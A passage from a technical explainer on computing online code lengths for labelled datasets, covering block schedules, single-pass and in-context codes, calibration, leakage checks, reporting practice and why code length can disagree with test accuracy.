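A code with S blocks takes S − 1 training runs. The example has four, on 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels, for 1,500 examples in all. That is slightly less than one ordinary run on the full dataset if the number of epochs stays the same. A fifth run on all 1,600 labels adds nothing to the code length, but it produces the final model, which Bob could also train and which is needed to compute measures such as excess description length (EDL).

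Retraining after every label would take 1,599 runs on a total of 1,279,200 examples, about 850 times as many as with blocks. This total grows with the square of n, so people who train neural networks use blocks.

Repeats and tuning usually take more compute than splitting the data into blocks. Perez and colleagues used nine blocks, which required eight training runs per seed, and five random seeds, so each code length they reported took 40 runs. For a dataset of 10,000 labels, the eight runs for one seed train on about 11,300 examples in total. Searching over 20 hyperparameter settings at every stage would multiply that total by 20, so they searched with the first seed only and reused the best settings for the other four.

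### A single pass through the data

A network that trains on small batches already makes most of the predictions an online code needs. It computes the loss on each batch, then updates its weights. During the first epoch, every batch is new to the network, so the loss before the update is the code length for sending those labels to Bob. With batches of 32, the 1,600 labels make 50 blocks, and Bob's model takes one training step per block instead of retraining from scratch.

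```
function single_pass_code_length(model, batches):
    nats = 0
    for each batch (x, y) in one epoch:
        loss = sum of -ln(model.probability(y[i], given x[i])) over the batch
        nats = nats + loss
        update model to reduce loss
    return nats / ln(2)
```

For fine-tuning, Donoway and colleagues define the code length using the starting model's predictions instead of the uniform code for the first batch. Training can continue for any number of epochs, but only the first epoch adds to the code length.

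Most training software logs the loss from before each update, so a log from an old run may be enough to compute the code length. It needs to include every batch of the first epoch, along with the batch sizes, since software usually records the mean loss rather than the total. A log that shows a running average, or every fiftieth batch, gives only an estimate.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026), a paper about pretraining language models on program-generated text, shows how the units can differ. For each program, a small network made one pass over 40,000 fresh streams of text. The researchers recorded the mean loss per token before each update, subtracted the network's final loss on held-out streams from each value, and summed the differences over all training steps. The result is in nats per token summed over steps, so converting it to bits requires multiplying by the number of tokens in a batch and dividing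 by ln 2.

A network learns less from one gradient step on a batch than from training to convergence, so the plain single-pass code tends to be longer than the block-wise one. Bornschein and colleagues make up much of the difference with replay, in which the network also trains on earlier examples after each new batch. Bob already has those labels, so he can repeat the same steps. A label's loss counts only the first time, before the network has trained on it. To avoid holding the whole dataset in memory, they keep several pointers into the stored sequence. Each pointer reads the examples in order and occasionally jumps back to the start. When the learner has reached position t, a jump probability of 1/t at each step spreads the replay roughly evenly over the examples seen so far.

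They compared this method with block-wise retraining on four datasets, using 250 runs with random settings for each method (100 on the much larger ImageNet). The single pass with replay gave the shortest codes at most computing budgets, but retraining from scratch did better on CIFAR-100 at the largest budgets. They suspect that a network that keeps training from old weights generalises less well than one trained from scratch on the same data. On CIFAR-100, one of their networks had a test error of 32.0% after the online run and 28.1% after ordinary training. On ImageNet, the shortest code from ResNet-50, a standard network, came from a hand-tuned online run that used about twice as much computation as the best ordinary run.

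A network retrained from scratch for each block and one trained continuously are different learners, even with the same architecture. Comparing a block-wise code length for one dataset with a single-pass code length for another would therefore mix the effect of the training method with the effect of the data.

### Which training losses are code lengths

A training loss is a code length if Bob can compute the same probabilities before he receives the label and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true label, with nothing added or changed.

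Losses from a second epoch fail the first condition because the network has already trained on the labels it is predicting. If a large network has memorised random labels, its loss on them is near zero, so adding up its later losses would wrongly imply that random labels compress to almost nothing.

Losses computed after the update fail for the same reason, though the error is harder to notice. In the spam example, Alice and Bob predicted each email with the rule (spam so far + 1) / (emails so far + 2). Before the first email, the rule gives spam a probability of 1/2, so the first label takes 1 bit. If that email is spam and they update the counts before computing the loss, the probability becomes 2/3 and the label seems to take only 0.585 bits. But if the first email were legitimate, the updated rule would give "not spam" a probability of 2/3 as well. The two probabilities add up to 4/3,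 and no code can match probabilities that add up to more than 1.

The after-update losses for all 10,000 emails total 7,214 bits. This is 12 bits below the correct total of 7,226, and also below the 7,219 bits needed with the best single spam rate chosen after seeing every label. The error is small because the rule learns only one number. A network that can memorise a batch in a few steps would produce a much larger error.

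Label smoothing breaks the second condition. This common training technique replaces the true label with a softened target to keep the network from becoming too confident. With four classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.925 for the true class and 0.025 for each of the others. If a model gives the true class 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the label takes 0.044 bits to send, but the smoothed loss is 0.54 bits. No model can bring that loss below 0.50 bits. When the model gives the true class a very low probability, the smoothed loss can be smaller than the code length, so there is no simple correction.

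Training on smoothed labels is fine as long as the total uses the plain loss. Bornschein and colleagues did this on ImageNet, where smoothing shortened the code from 2.33 to 2.28 million nats. The same applies to training losses that give rare classes extra weight, penalize large parameters, or blend two images and their labels. Software often reports these altered losses by default, so the plain loss may need a separate line of code.

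Losses computed with dropout or data augmentation (random changes to the inputs, such as flipping or cropping an image) still give a valid code length if the random choices don't depend on the labels, because Bob can reproduce those choices from the same seed. But the randomness makes the predictions worse and the code longer, so Bornschein and colleagues compute the code length from the loss on the original image and update the model using the loss on the altered one.

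When a language model predicts a label that is several tokens long, the label's code length is the sum of the losses on its tokens, not their mean. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer's tokens, because a model quickly learns to write a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", and that early improvement can hide how fast it learns the task.

A language model also spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. If it gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability, a one-token label would take about 15.6 bits, though a choice among four classes takes only 2. Dividing each label's probability by the combined probability of all the permitted labels corrects this. Bob knows the list of permitted labels, so the result is still a valid code, and it is never longer than the original.

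### Learning from examples in the prompt

Large language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The prompt contains an email, its label, a second email, its label and so on, and the model predicts each label from the text before it. These predictions also give an online code. Alice and Bob share the model and the format of the prompt. Bob runs his copy on the first email to get probabilities for the label, which he uses to decode Alice's bits. He then adds the label to his prompt and moves on to the second email.

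Alice needs only one run of the model to compute the code length. In a single forward pass, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts every token in a text from the tokens before it. She gives it the whole prompt with the true labels in place and keeps only the losses on the label tokens, because Bob already has the emails. As Chlon and Huang note, this one pass returns the loss of every label given all the earlier ones. If all 1,600 labels in the example fitted in the prompt, it would give the exact label-by-label code length, which would otherwise take 1,599 training runs.

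*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) shows that next-token loss, which training reduces in such models, is itself an online code length. If the training data consist of many small datasets, each from a different task, training shortens their total code length. The network's weights then act as the learner, and the model learned for the current task exists only in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while reading the prompt.

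Training on many tasks matters because a network trained on a single dataset could memorise it and then "compress" it perfectly. The code length doesn't count the information stored in the learner. For the same reason, an in-context code length is too short if the labelled dataset was in the language model's pretraining data.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the idea on artificial tasks. In one, the network had to predict the output of a noisy linear function. In another, based on the game Mastermind, it learned from the scores of random guesses at a hidden eight-digit code. They compared next-token training with training that only rewarded a good fit to the examples in the prompt. Next-token training found simpler rules that worked better on new examples, while the other method overfitted. They also found that current in-context learners tend to underfit and can fail on unfamiliar kinds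 of task. A long in-context code can therefore mean that the model is a poor learner for the task, even when the labels are easy to predict by other means.

Fine-tuning the same model on the same examples gives a second code length, the sum of its first-epoch losses, and Chlon and Huang treat the two as directly comparable. The totals don't show which method is better at a given number of examples, because the learning curves can cross. In their test on predicting air pressure over wing sections, a method that learned from examples in its input did better with few designs, but a small trained network overtook it somewhere between 32 and 128. Someone choosing a method for 128 examples should compare the losses at that size.

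They made such a comparison on two tables of data with TabPFN, a network that reads labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the labels of new ones. With 128 labelled rows from a spam dataset, it needed 0.33 bits per new label. XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, needed 0.56 after training on the same rows. These figures are the heights of the two learning curves at 128 examples, and each method's code length would be the area under its curve up to that point.

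The first few labels in a prompt often take many bits to encode because the earlier text hasn't yet established which words serve as labels or how the answers look. This has little to do with the task. Chlon and Huang show that even examples with no information about the new label can shorten its code, by up to a fixed amount, because they correct the model's initial predictions. This explains why examples with random labels can improve a language model's answers. For a short prompt, learning the format may account for much of the code length.

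Once a long dataset reaches the limit on how much text the model can read at once, each new example pushes out an old one. The losses still form a valid code, but the learning curve goes flat. Chlon and Huang measured this on a regression task with a small transformer that could see only the last 8 or 16 examples. The transformer stopped improving once the examples no longer all fitted, while fine-tuning on all of them kept improving. Fine-tuning was better from 128 examples onwards when the limit was 8, and from 256 when it was 16.

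## Settings that change the code length and how errors show

The online code length depends on how the learner trains as well as on the labels. On CIFAR-10, the best network that Blier and Ollivier tried took 45.3 kilobits under the plain online code, and 34.9 when Alice could also choose how long to train it before each block. Both figures are valid, and a poor training setting only makes the code longer than necessary. Other mistakes make the code too short by giving Bob information about the labels that Alice hasn't sent, so the total is for a message that he couldn't decode.

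### Block sizes

Most schedules grow the training set by a constant factor at each step. Blier and Ollivier doubled it each time. Perez and colleagues used nine blocks, the first with 64 labels, so for a dataset of 10,000 labels each training set is 1.88 times the size of the last. Yang and colleagues used up to 40 blocks. For the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-100, their first block held 250, and each training set was about 15% larger than the one before.

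Finer blocks usually shorten the code, and a simple learning curve shows by how much. Suppose that the loss after training on t labels is c/√t bits, for some constant c. A block that runs from label t to label rt then takes c(r − 1)√t bits. Retraining after every label would take the area under the curve over the same stretch, which is 2c(√r − 1)√t. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{block-wise length}}{\text{label-by-label length}} = \frac{\sqrt{r} + 1}{2}.$$

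The price of a small r is compute. One epoch over every training set in the schedule comes to about n/(r − 1) examples.

| Schedule | Growth factor r | Examples per epoch, as a multiple of the dataset | Extra length on this learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 2 | 1.0 | 21% |
| Nine blocks, from 64 to 10,000 labels | 1.88 | 1.1 | 19% |
| 40 blocks, from 250 to 50,000 labels | 1.15 | 6.8 | 3.5% |

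The extra length comes only from the part of the loss that more training would remove. If label noise adds 0.3 bits per label, it adds the same amount under every schedule. Yang and colleagues also reduced compute by training for 40 epochs on the smallest sets and for 200 only on those with at least half the data. With those epoch counts, their schedule takes about five times as much compute as the final run.

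A fixed number of blocks makes larger datasets look harder than they are. With a million labels, nine blocks starting from 64 labels grow by a factor of 3.3, and the extra code length on the same curve rises from 19% to 41%. When comparing datasets of different sizes, it is better to fix the growth factor and let the number of blocks vary.

A schedule is too coarse if the loss per label still drops sharply between the last few blocks, where most of the labels are. Splitting every block in two and recomputing the total tests this directly. If the total changes by less than the spread between random seeds, the original blocks were fine enough.

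The first block has to be large enough to include every class. A random draw of 250 CIFAR-100 labels misses about eight of the 100 classes on average, and Blier and Ollivier's first ten CIFAR-10 labels would typically miss three or four of the ten. The network soon gives the missing classes probabilities near zero, and a label with probability 0.0001 takes 13 bits. The error shows up as an early block that takes more bits than it would with the uniform code. Alice and Bob can limit the damage by mixing a little of the uniform code into each prediction. With ten classes and a 1% share of the uniform code, no label can take more than 10 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.0145 bits to any label. Over 50,000 labels this could add up to 725 bits, so they should stop mixing after the first few blocks.

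### Early overfitting and the switch code

A flexible model often predicts worse than a simple one when data are scarce and better when they are plentiful. Its total code length can remain longer well after its predictions have become better, which van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) call the catch-up phenomenon in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*. They encoded *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two models, one predicting each character from the previous character and the other from the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters, by which point its code was roughly 40,000 bits shorter. The richer model predicted better after that, but its total code length didn't drop below the simpler model's until about character 310,000.

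A Bayesian average of the two models doesn't solve this, because it follows whichever model has the shorter total code length so far. It kept using the worse predictor for some 210,000 characters. Alice could have used about 18 bits to tell Bob where to change models.

Neural networks show the same lag. Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 network predicted better than the uniform code after about 1,000 labels, but its running total stayed above the uniform code's until about 5,000. A shallow network with one wide layer did worse than the uniform code for the first 10,000 labels. The sign of this lag is a running total above the uniform code's while the current block's code length is well below the uniform code's for that block.

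The remedy is a switch code, in which Alice encodes each block with whichever of M models does best on it and tells Bob which one she used. If model m takes L(s, m) bits for the block after training run s, the total is

$$L^{\text{switch}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \Big( \log_2 M + \min_m L(s, m) \Big).$$

Learner B, from the example with 1,600 labels, took 210 bits for its second block, while the uniform code needed 200. If Alice can choose between B and the uniform code for each block, she saves those 10 bits but adds 1 bit to each of the four blocks to record her choice, so B's total drops from 1,670 bits to 1,664.

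The savings on images were far larger. Blier and Ollivier let Alice choose, for each of 13 blocks, among the uniform code, a small convolutional network, and a 13-layer network trained with and without data augmentation and batch normalisation. Recording these choices takes 26 bits, and the code length fell from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. Using a single network and choosing only when to stop training, from at most ten epochs, gave 34.9 kilobits and took about 45 bits to record the choices. On MNIST, where the lag was slight, each version saved only 50 bits.

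Alice can avoid naming a model by encoding the block with the average of the M models' probabilities for the whole block. This code is at most log2 M bits longer than the best model's code, and it is shorter if several models do well. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* extends this to averages over whole sequences of models, with a running time proportional to the number of labels times the number of models. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) applies such codes to probes and compares several rules for moving between them. One rule, fixed share, raises or lowers each model's weight according to how well it predicted the last label, then moves a constant fraction of the weight between models so that a model with a bad start can recover quickly.

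The length of a switch code reflects a set of learners. This suits Perez and colleagues, who want to measure a property of the dataset and so try to depend less on any one model. Switching between two architectures doesn't work for comparing them, because both would get the same code length. Switching between stopping times within each architecture keeps the comparison fair.

This lag may depend less on the network's size than on its overconfidence. When Bornschein and colleagues adjusted their networks' confidence throughout, a 101-layer network beat shallower ones on ImageNet from the start, and narrower networks did worse at every stage on CIFAR-100. The classical account predicts that smaller networks lead early on.

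### Retraining, warm starts and rehearsal

At the end of each block, the learner can restart from random weights or continue from its current weights, which is called a warm start. It can instead make a single pass through the data with replay, also called rehearsal.

Retraining from scratch is the cleanest choice, because each model is the one that ordinary training would produce from that many labels. Each model can also be trained with an ordinary learning-rate schedule. Many training recipes lower the learning rate gradually towards the end of the run, but a single pass has no obvious end because new data keep arriving. Yang and colleagues, who used warm starts on CIFAR-100, rebuilt the schedule for every block.

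Warm starts, which continue training from old weights, save compute. But in Bornschein and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, warm-started networks predicted worse just after a block end than networks trained from scratch, and about as well as networks trained in a single pass. The researchers cite a remedy from Ash and Adams (2020), which shrinks the weights and adds some noise before training continues, but they know of no technique that reliably closes the gap. The problem can't be seen in the early blocks, but it leaves the final network with a higher test error than an ordinary run of the same architecture.

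Rehearsal let Bornschein and colleagues get a shorter code on CIFAR-10 with a single network than Blier and Ollivier's four-option switch code. On ImageNet, Bornschein and colleagues reached 1.93 million nats, or about 2,780 kilobits. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020), which retrained in blocks, reached about 4,790 kilobits, and the uniform code takes about 12,800.

Much of the improvement came from the training recipe. Three techniques were added separately to a plain version of the single pass: label smoothing, forward-calibration (which adjusts the network's confidence during the pass) and weight standardisation (which rescales the weights of each convolutional filter). The table gives the code lengths in kilobits.

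| Dataset and network | Plain | Forward-calibration | Label smoothing | Weight standardisation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG++ | 46.7 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 38.1 | 33.6 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG++ | 149 | 145 | 148 | 134 | 129 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3,361 | 3,275 | 3,289 | – | 3,188 |

On CIFAR-10, a change to the architecture shortened the code by ten times as much as calibration did. Two groups using similar networks can therefore report online code lengths for CIFAR-10 that differ by a quarter or more for reasons unrelated to the data.

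The amount and kind of rehearsal also matter. On ImageNet, too much rehearsal lengthened the code. Limiting the memory for old examples also lengthened it, and did so more when the learner stored examples at random than when it always dropped the oldest, probably because with random storage the learner never rehearses some examples. Rehearsing all earlier examples equally often worked best on shuffled data, but on photographs ordered by date, rehearsing recent ones more often worked better.

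*Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* combines rehearsal with in-context learning. A transformer reads up to several hundred recent examples with their labels while gradient steps keep updating its weights. The task was to predict where each of 37 million dated photographs came from. With fixed image features from a pretrained network, rehearsal alone had reached about 38% average accuracy, and the new method reached 59%. These are accuracies, not code lengths, so they don't show how many bits the method would save on shuffled labels, where recent examples are no more useful than old ones.

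In all these methods, the learner trains only on a prefix of the dataset at each step. Flood and Lio (2024), in *Prechastic Coding*, question this limit and replace it with a guided, noisy sequence of learning steps, which they report can rival the online code in some settings. For now, the online code is the better-tested choice.

### Temperature

Networks trained on few labels are often overconfident, which adds many bits to the code length but leaves accuracy unchanged. The standard correction divides the network's raw class scores by a single number, the temperature T, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, one below 1 makes them more extreme, and neither changes the top-ranked class.

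If a two-class model gives its preferred class probability 0.99 but is right only 75% of the time, its average code length is 1.67 bits per label, more than the 1 bit of the uniform code. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4.2 lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.75 and the average code length to 0.81 bits.

The temperature must be fitted on labels that Bob has but that the network hasn't trained on. A large network gives its training labels probabilities close to 1, so a temperature fitted on them would make the overconfidence worse. Perez and colleagues choose the temperature on the same held-out tenth of the earlier labels that they use for their other settings, trying 1,000 values between 0.1 and 100. *Small Data, Big Decisions* alternates training steps on the weights with steps that fit the temperature on held-out data. This kept the loss on unseen examples from rising again late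 in training, even for networks with orders of magnitude more parameters than training examples.

Holding out labels leaves the network 10% fewer to train on, which raises the loss by about 5% on the c/√t learning curve. Forward-calibration avoids this by using each new batch first to compute the code length, then to adjust the temperature by one gradient step, and last to train the weights. The temperature is therefore still adjusted on labels the network has not yet trained on. The temperature step adds almost no computation, because it uses the same predictions as the code length.

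Temperature correction matters most when the training set is small, but it is also least reliable then. With 64 labels, the held-out tenth is six labels. If the network gets all six right, the best-fitting temperature is as close to zero as the search allows, and the next mistake could add dozens of bits to the code length. A sensible rule is never to let the temperature go below 1. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which trains open models to make decisions from a fixed set of options, adopts this rule after finding that temperatures fitted on one set of questions did not always suit another.

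A temperature fitted on another dataset can also increase the log loss. In *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a temperature fitted on synthetic questions raised the log loss on a public dataset of user requests from 0.123 to 0.232. Refitting the temperature at the end of each block is safer. If that is too noisy, Alice can look at the next block, pick the best of 1,000 temperatures for it, and send Bob 10 bits to identify her choice.

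### Hyperparameters chosen with later labels in view

People often tune a learner on the whole dataset before computing its online code length, so the learning rate depends on labels that Bob hasn't received. One such choice matters little, since telling Bob which of Bornschein and colleagues' 250 random settings was best takes only 8 bits. The extra bits matter more if someone chooses settings separately for every block, or if the dataset has only a few hundred labels.

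Reusing settings across seeds also leaks a little information about the labels. Perez and colleagues reused the settings from their first seed for four others, which put the examples in different orders. A label that helped choose a setting under the first order may come later under another. With 20 candidate settings and eight training runs, the correction is at most 35 bits per seed.

Choices that nobody can count are harder to correct for. For example, someone may read the labels and then write a prompt that explains the difficult cases. The prompt's text gives an upper limit on the correction, since 200 plain characters take at most 1,600 bits, but that may be a large share of the total code length for a small dataset.

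Hyperparameters can instead be chosen using past labels only. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) does this for tasks with too few examples to spare any for validation. It tests the model on each example under every hyperparameter setting before adding that example to the training data, then picks the setting with the best running score. The final results come from separate test sets, because the running score includes early predictions made after training on only a few examples.

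Shuffling the labels among the inputs and running everything again, including tuning, catches most leaks of this kind. The inputs then carry no information about the labels, so the code should be about as long as the class-frequency code or longer. If it is clearly shorter, Bob is getting information that the code length doesn't count.

### Order and seeds

The code length depends on the order of the examples. Donoway and colleagues note that for shuffled data the order adds variance without changing the expected code length, and recommend using the same order for every learner in a comparison or averaging over several orders. The starting weights and other random choices in training add more variance, so Perez and colleagues report the mean and standard error over five seeds.

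Suppose learner A's code is 1,320, 1,290, 1,365, 1,310 and 1,340 bits long under five seeds, with a mean of 1,325 and a standard error of about 13. A gap of 350 bits between A and B is then clear, but a gap of 20 could be due to the choice of seeds. When both learners use the same five orders, it is better to average the difference within each order, because an order that begins with unusually hard examples lengthens both codes. Alice could validly report only the shortest of the five codes if she added 2.3 bits to name the seed, but this would hide how much the result varies.

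The order of the data can hold a lot of information, which shuffling removes. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* tested this kind of effect on dated photographs. A version of the model that was given only the places of earlier photographs predicted the right place 18% of the time, and a version that was given only the current image did so 19% of the time. People upload many photographs from the same trip, so the last few places are a strong clue to the next. The original order is right for measuring how well a learner would do on the stream as it arrives, but measuring how much information the images give about the places requires shuffling.

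### Duplicates and labels the learner already has

Web-scraped datasets often contain duplicates. Bornschein and colleagues imagine a collection with three copies of every photograph, of which a random 10% becomes the test set. About 99% of the test photographs then have a copy in the training set, so a model that only memorises scores almost perfectly. They conclude that the online code is immune to this problem, because the model must predict the first copy of each photograph before it can memorise it.

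Duplicates in the data let a model compress the labels by memorising them. With 10,000 different photographs in ten classes and three copies of each, a model that only memorises uses 3.3 bits for each first copy and almost none for the others. Its total is about 33 kilobits, against 100 for the uniform code, so it reaches a compression factor of 3 without any ability to classify new photographs. The online code still ranks it below a model that generalises, but the compression factor alone would be misleading. Removing duplicates before shuffling solves the problem. When duplicates are hard to define, as with two photographs of the same scene taken a second apart, one can check for the effect by giving each group of near-copies one random label and seeing whether the code beats the uniform one.

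Pretraining is a more serious source of leakage, because the starting weights may already hold the labels and the code length leaves those weights out. Including them would add 112 gigabits for a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, far more than any dataset of labels would take. Bornschein and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, whose developers found some overlap between its training text and their test data only after training, when retraining was too expensive.

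Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this error, since the model has memorised the true ones. The symptom is a very low loss on the first few labels, before any training on the task, but a capable model can also predict these correctly without having memorised them. Rewording the inputs or writing new examples of the same kind helps separate the two explanations. If the model needs 0.1 bits per label on the public dataset and 0.8 on new examples of similar difficulty, it was probably trained on the public ones.

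### Scoring only the answer tokens

When a language model is used as a classifier, only part of the text it predicts is the label. The code length should leave out the question's tokens, because Bob already has the question and its tokens would make up most of the total. For example, a 100-token question at 3 bits per token adds 300 bits, while a four-way label takes 2 bits under the uniform code.

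When responses contain a fixed phrase around the answer, the mean loss per token can overstate what the model has learned about the labels. Suppose every response is a six-token phrase followed by one token for the chosen option, A to D. Before fine-tuning, each token takes 2 bits. After a few dozen examples, the phrase takes almost no bits, but the option still takes 1.9, close to the 2 bits expected from chance. The mean loss per token has fallen by 86%, from 2 bits to 0.27, while the code length of the label has fallen by only 5%. The usual sign of this error is a steep fall in loss over the first few dozen examples, followed by a long flat stretch.

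Scoring only the answer tokens, as Donoway and colleagues recommend, removes most of this effect. Some of it remains because the model may at first split its probability among "B", "b" and "(B)". Dividing the correct label's probability by the combined probability of all permitted labels corrects for this. If the answers are free text with no list of permitted labels, the score has to include the token that ends the answer. Otherwise Bob can't tell whether "New" is complete or the beginning of "New York".

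### What to report

A code length that others can reproduce and compare comes with the following details:

- the number of labels and classes, with the lengths of the uniform and class-frequency codes in bits
- the architecture, starting weights, optimiser, stopping rule and any data augmentation
- the code for the first block, the block ends and the number of bits for each block as well as the total
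- whether the network starts afresh, continues or rehearses, and how much it rehearses
- which labels set the temperature, and any limits on it
- every choice that drew on later labels, the number of options and the bits added to pay for it
- the number of orders and seeds, the mean and standard error, and whether competing learners used the same orders
- the treatment of duplicates, and any evidence on whether a pretrained model has met the labels
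- for a language model, the exact format of the prompt, the tokens that count, and whether the probabilities cover the whole vocabulary or only the permitted labels
- the code length that the same procedure gives for shuffled labels

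## Why code length and test accuracy can disagree

Two classifiers with the same test accuracy can have very different code lengths, and a more accurate classifier can have a longer code than a less accurate one. This is because code length, unlike test accuracy, depends on how confident the model is and on how well the learner predicted when it had few labels to train on. The scores can also disagree when no model in the class describes the data correctly. In that case, the classifier with the shortest code may be less accurate than another in the same class, however much data there is.

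### Confidence

A uniform code needs 1,000 bits for 1,000 labels in two classes. A model that gets 950 of them right and always gives its preferred class probability 0.95 encodes them in about 286 bits. If it gets the same 950 right but always gives its preferred class probability 0.999, it needs about 500 bits, because each mistake takes about 10 bits instead of 4.3.

| Labels right | Probability given to the preferred class | Code length, bits |
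|---|---|---|
| 950 | 0.95 on every label | 286 |
| 950 | 0.999 on every label | 500 |
| 900 | 0.9 on every label | 469 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 on every label | 971 |
| 950 | 0.999 on 900 labels, all right; 0.5 on the other 100, half right | 101 |

The model with 900 right answers makes twice as many mistakes as the model that always gives its prediction a probability of 0.999, but it has a shorter code. A model that makes no mistakes but is barely confident saves only 29 bits compared with a uniform code.

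Recalibration would shorten the 500-bit model's code to 286 bits but no further. The 101-bit model is equally accurate, but its code is even shorter because it separates the 900 labels it can predict from the 100 it guesses, a distinction that accuracy does not measure.

During training, the log loss on unseen examples can get worse while the classifier gets better at telling the classes apart. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the log loss into the part due to poor calibration and the remainder, which they call refinement error. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and estimated both parts on held-out images by fitting a temperature after each epoch. Refinement error reached its minimum at a later epoch than the total loss. Between those epochs, the loss rose only because the network was becoming overconfident. Guo and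 colleagues had noticed in 2017 that log loss starts to overfit earlier in training than accuracy does.

Berta and colleagues explain this with a simple case in which a linear classifier separates two classes of points, each forming a bell-shaped cloud. The direction of the classifier's weight vector determines its error rate, and the length of the vector determines its confidence. Doubling every weight leaves each decision unchanged but pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. Once a network separates its training examples well, higher confidence keeps lowering the training loss, so the weights grow beyond what its accuracy on new examples justifies.

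The choice of optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) can make this worse. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that networks trained with the optimiser Muon have almost no calibration error on their training data but are severely overconfident on test data. More broadly, it finds that the gap between training and test calibration can grow even as accuracy improves.

Block-wise online codes are prone to this problem because the learner trains for many epochs on each training set. According to Berta and colleagues, large models trained in a single pass tend to be roughly calibrated, while fine-tuning over several epochs brings overconfidence back. Tuning the temperature before each block removes much of this overconfidence. Stopping at the epoch with the best validation loss after temperature scaling can also help. On three image datasets, it gave a lower test loss than stopping at the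 best raw validation loss, and it helped on most tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Results on smaller tabular datasets were noisier, so the early blocks of an online code may gain little. On tabular data, stopping at the best validation accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after temperature scaling. Accuracy and log loss can therefore favour different models even when both models are well calibrated.

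### The learning curve and its end point

Learners A and B, from the example with 1,600 labels, finished with the same loss, but B's code was 350 bits longer because B learned more slowly. If they also had the same final accuracy, a test set would not reveal that difference in learning speed.

Code length and test accuracy describe different networks, because people usually report test accuracy for the network trained on all the labels, and that network isn't used to encode any of them.

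B could even overtake A and still have the longer code, which is an example of the catch-up phenomenon. If B's loss settled 0.1 bits per label below A's after the 1,600th label, B's total would stay above A's for another 3,500 labels. Over a million labels, B's total would be far shorter and the early gap would make little difference. Code length and test accuracy therefore disagree in this way mostly on small datasets, or when a learner takes a long time to catch up.

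The early losses are also related to the final model's accuracy. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues found that regret was higher when the gap between training and test performance was larger.

### When no model in the class is right

In 2004, Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that the classifier with the shortest two-part code can have a higher error rate than the best classifier in the class, even with unlimited data.

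Their classifiers output a class and no probability. To send m labels, Alice first names a classifier c, which takes −log2 P(c) bits under a prior P that she and Bob have agreed on. She then tells Bob which labels c gets wrong. If there are k of those, the message takes

$$-\log_2 P(c) + \log_2 \binom{m}{k} \ \text{bits}.$$

The second term is close to m·H(k/m), where H(e) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability e. This code treats the classifier as equally likely to be wrong on every input. If that assumption is false, the model is misspecified.

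In a numerical version of their construction, each label is a fair coin flip, and each input is an endless list of binary features. Classifier 0 outputs feature 0, classifier 1 outputs feature 1, and so on. Feature 0 matches the label 80% of the time. On 40% of the examples, the easy ones, every other feature matches the label. On the remaining 60%, each of those features is an independent coin flip. Classifier 0 therefore has an error rate of 20%, and every other classifier has an error rate of 30%.

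With 10,000 labels, classifier 0 makes about 2,000 mistakes, and listing them takes about 7,200 bits. Each of the other classifiers has a probability of 2 to the power −6,000 of getting all 6,000 hard examples right by luck. There are infinitely many of them, so one of the first 2 to the power 6,000 or so will probably do it. Naming that classifier takes about 6,000 bits if the prior probabilities fall slowly enough down the list, and Alice then has no mistakes to list. Her message is therefore about 1,200 bits shorter with the lucky classifier, even though it gets 30% of new examples wrong. More data doesn't help, because both lengths grow in proportion to m.

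If the best classifier has error rate μ, choosing the classifier with the shortest code can give any error rate from μ to H(μ)/2. The gap is widest at μ = 20%, where the chosen classifier's error rate can reach 36%.

The Bayesian code, which averages over the classifiers, fails in a similar way, but here the extra compression is real. The classifiers that fit the training labels perfectly all agree on the easy examples and split evenly on the hard ones. Their average gives easy labels a probability near 1 and hard labels 1/2, which comes to 0.6 bits per label over all examples. Classifier 0, which has a constant error rate of 20%, uses 0.72 bits per label. The average compresses the labels better because it is less certain on the hard examples, but it picks the right class less often than classifier 0.

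The result depends on several conditions:

- The prior must have a heavy tail, meaning that naming the k-th classifier takes little more than log2 k bits. Rissanen's universal prior for the integers is one example. If the prior falls faster, like 1 over k to the power d, the limit H(μ)/2 shrinks to H(μ)/(2d), and the failure occurs only when the best error rate is small.
- The set of classifiers must have infinite VC dimension, so there's no limit to the number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. With a finite VC dimension, the posterior settles on the best classifier.
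- The model must be misspecified. If the labels really were the output of one classifier with random errors unrelated to the input, Bayesian inference would find that classifier.

One objection is that Bayesian inference wasn't designed for misspecified models. Grünwald and Langford answer that people routinely use it on them, since they rarely know how the noise in their labels depends on the inputs. Another objection is that Diaconis and Freedman had already shown that Bayesian inference can fail. Their examples gave the truth a prior probability of zero, whereas here the best classifier can have any prior probability below 1. It is also possible to enlarge the model by adding all mixtures of its distributions, for which convergence theorems exist, but the posterior may then converge on a distribution that classifies worse than the best original classifier.

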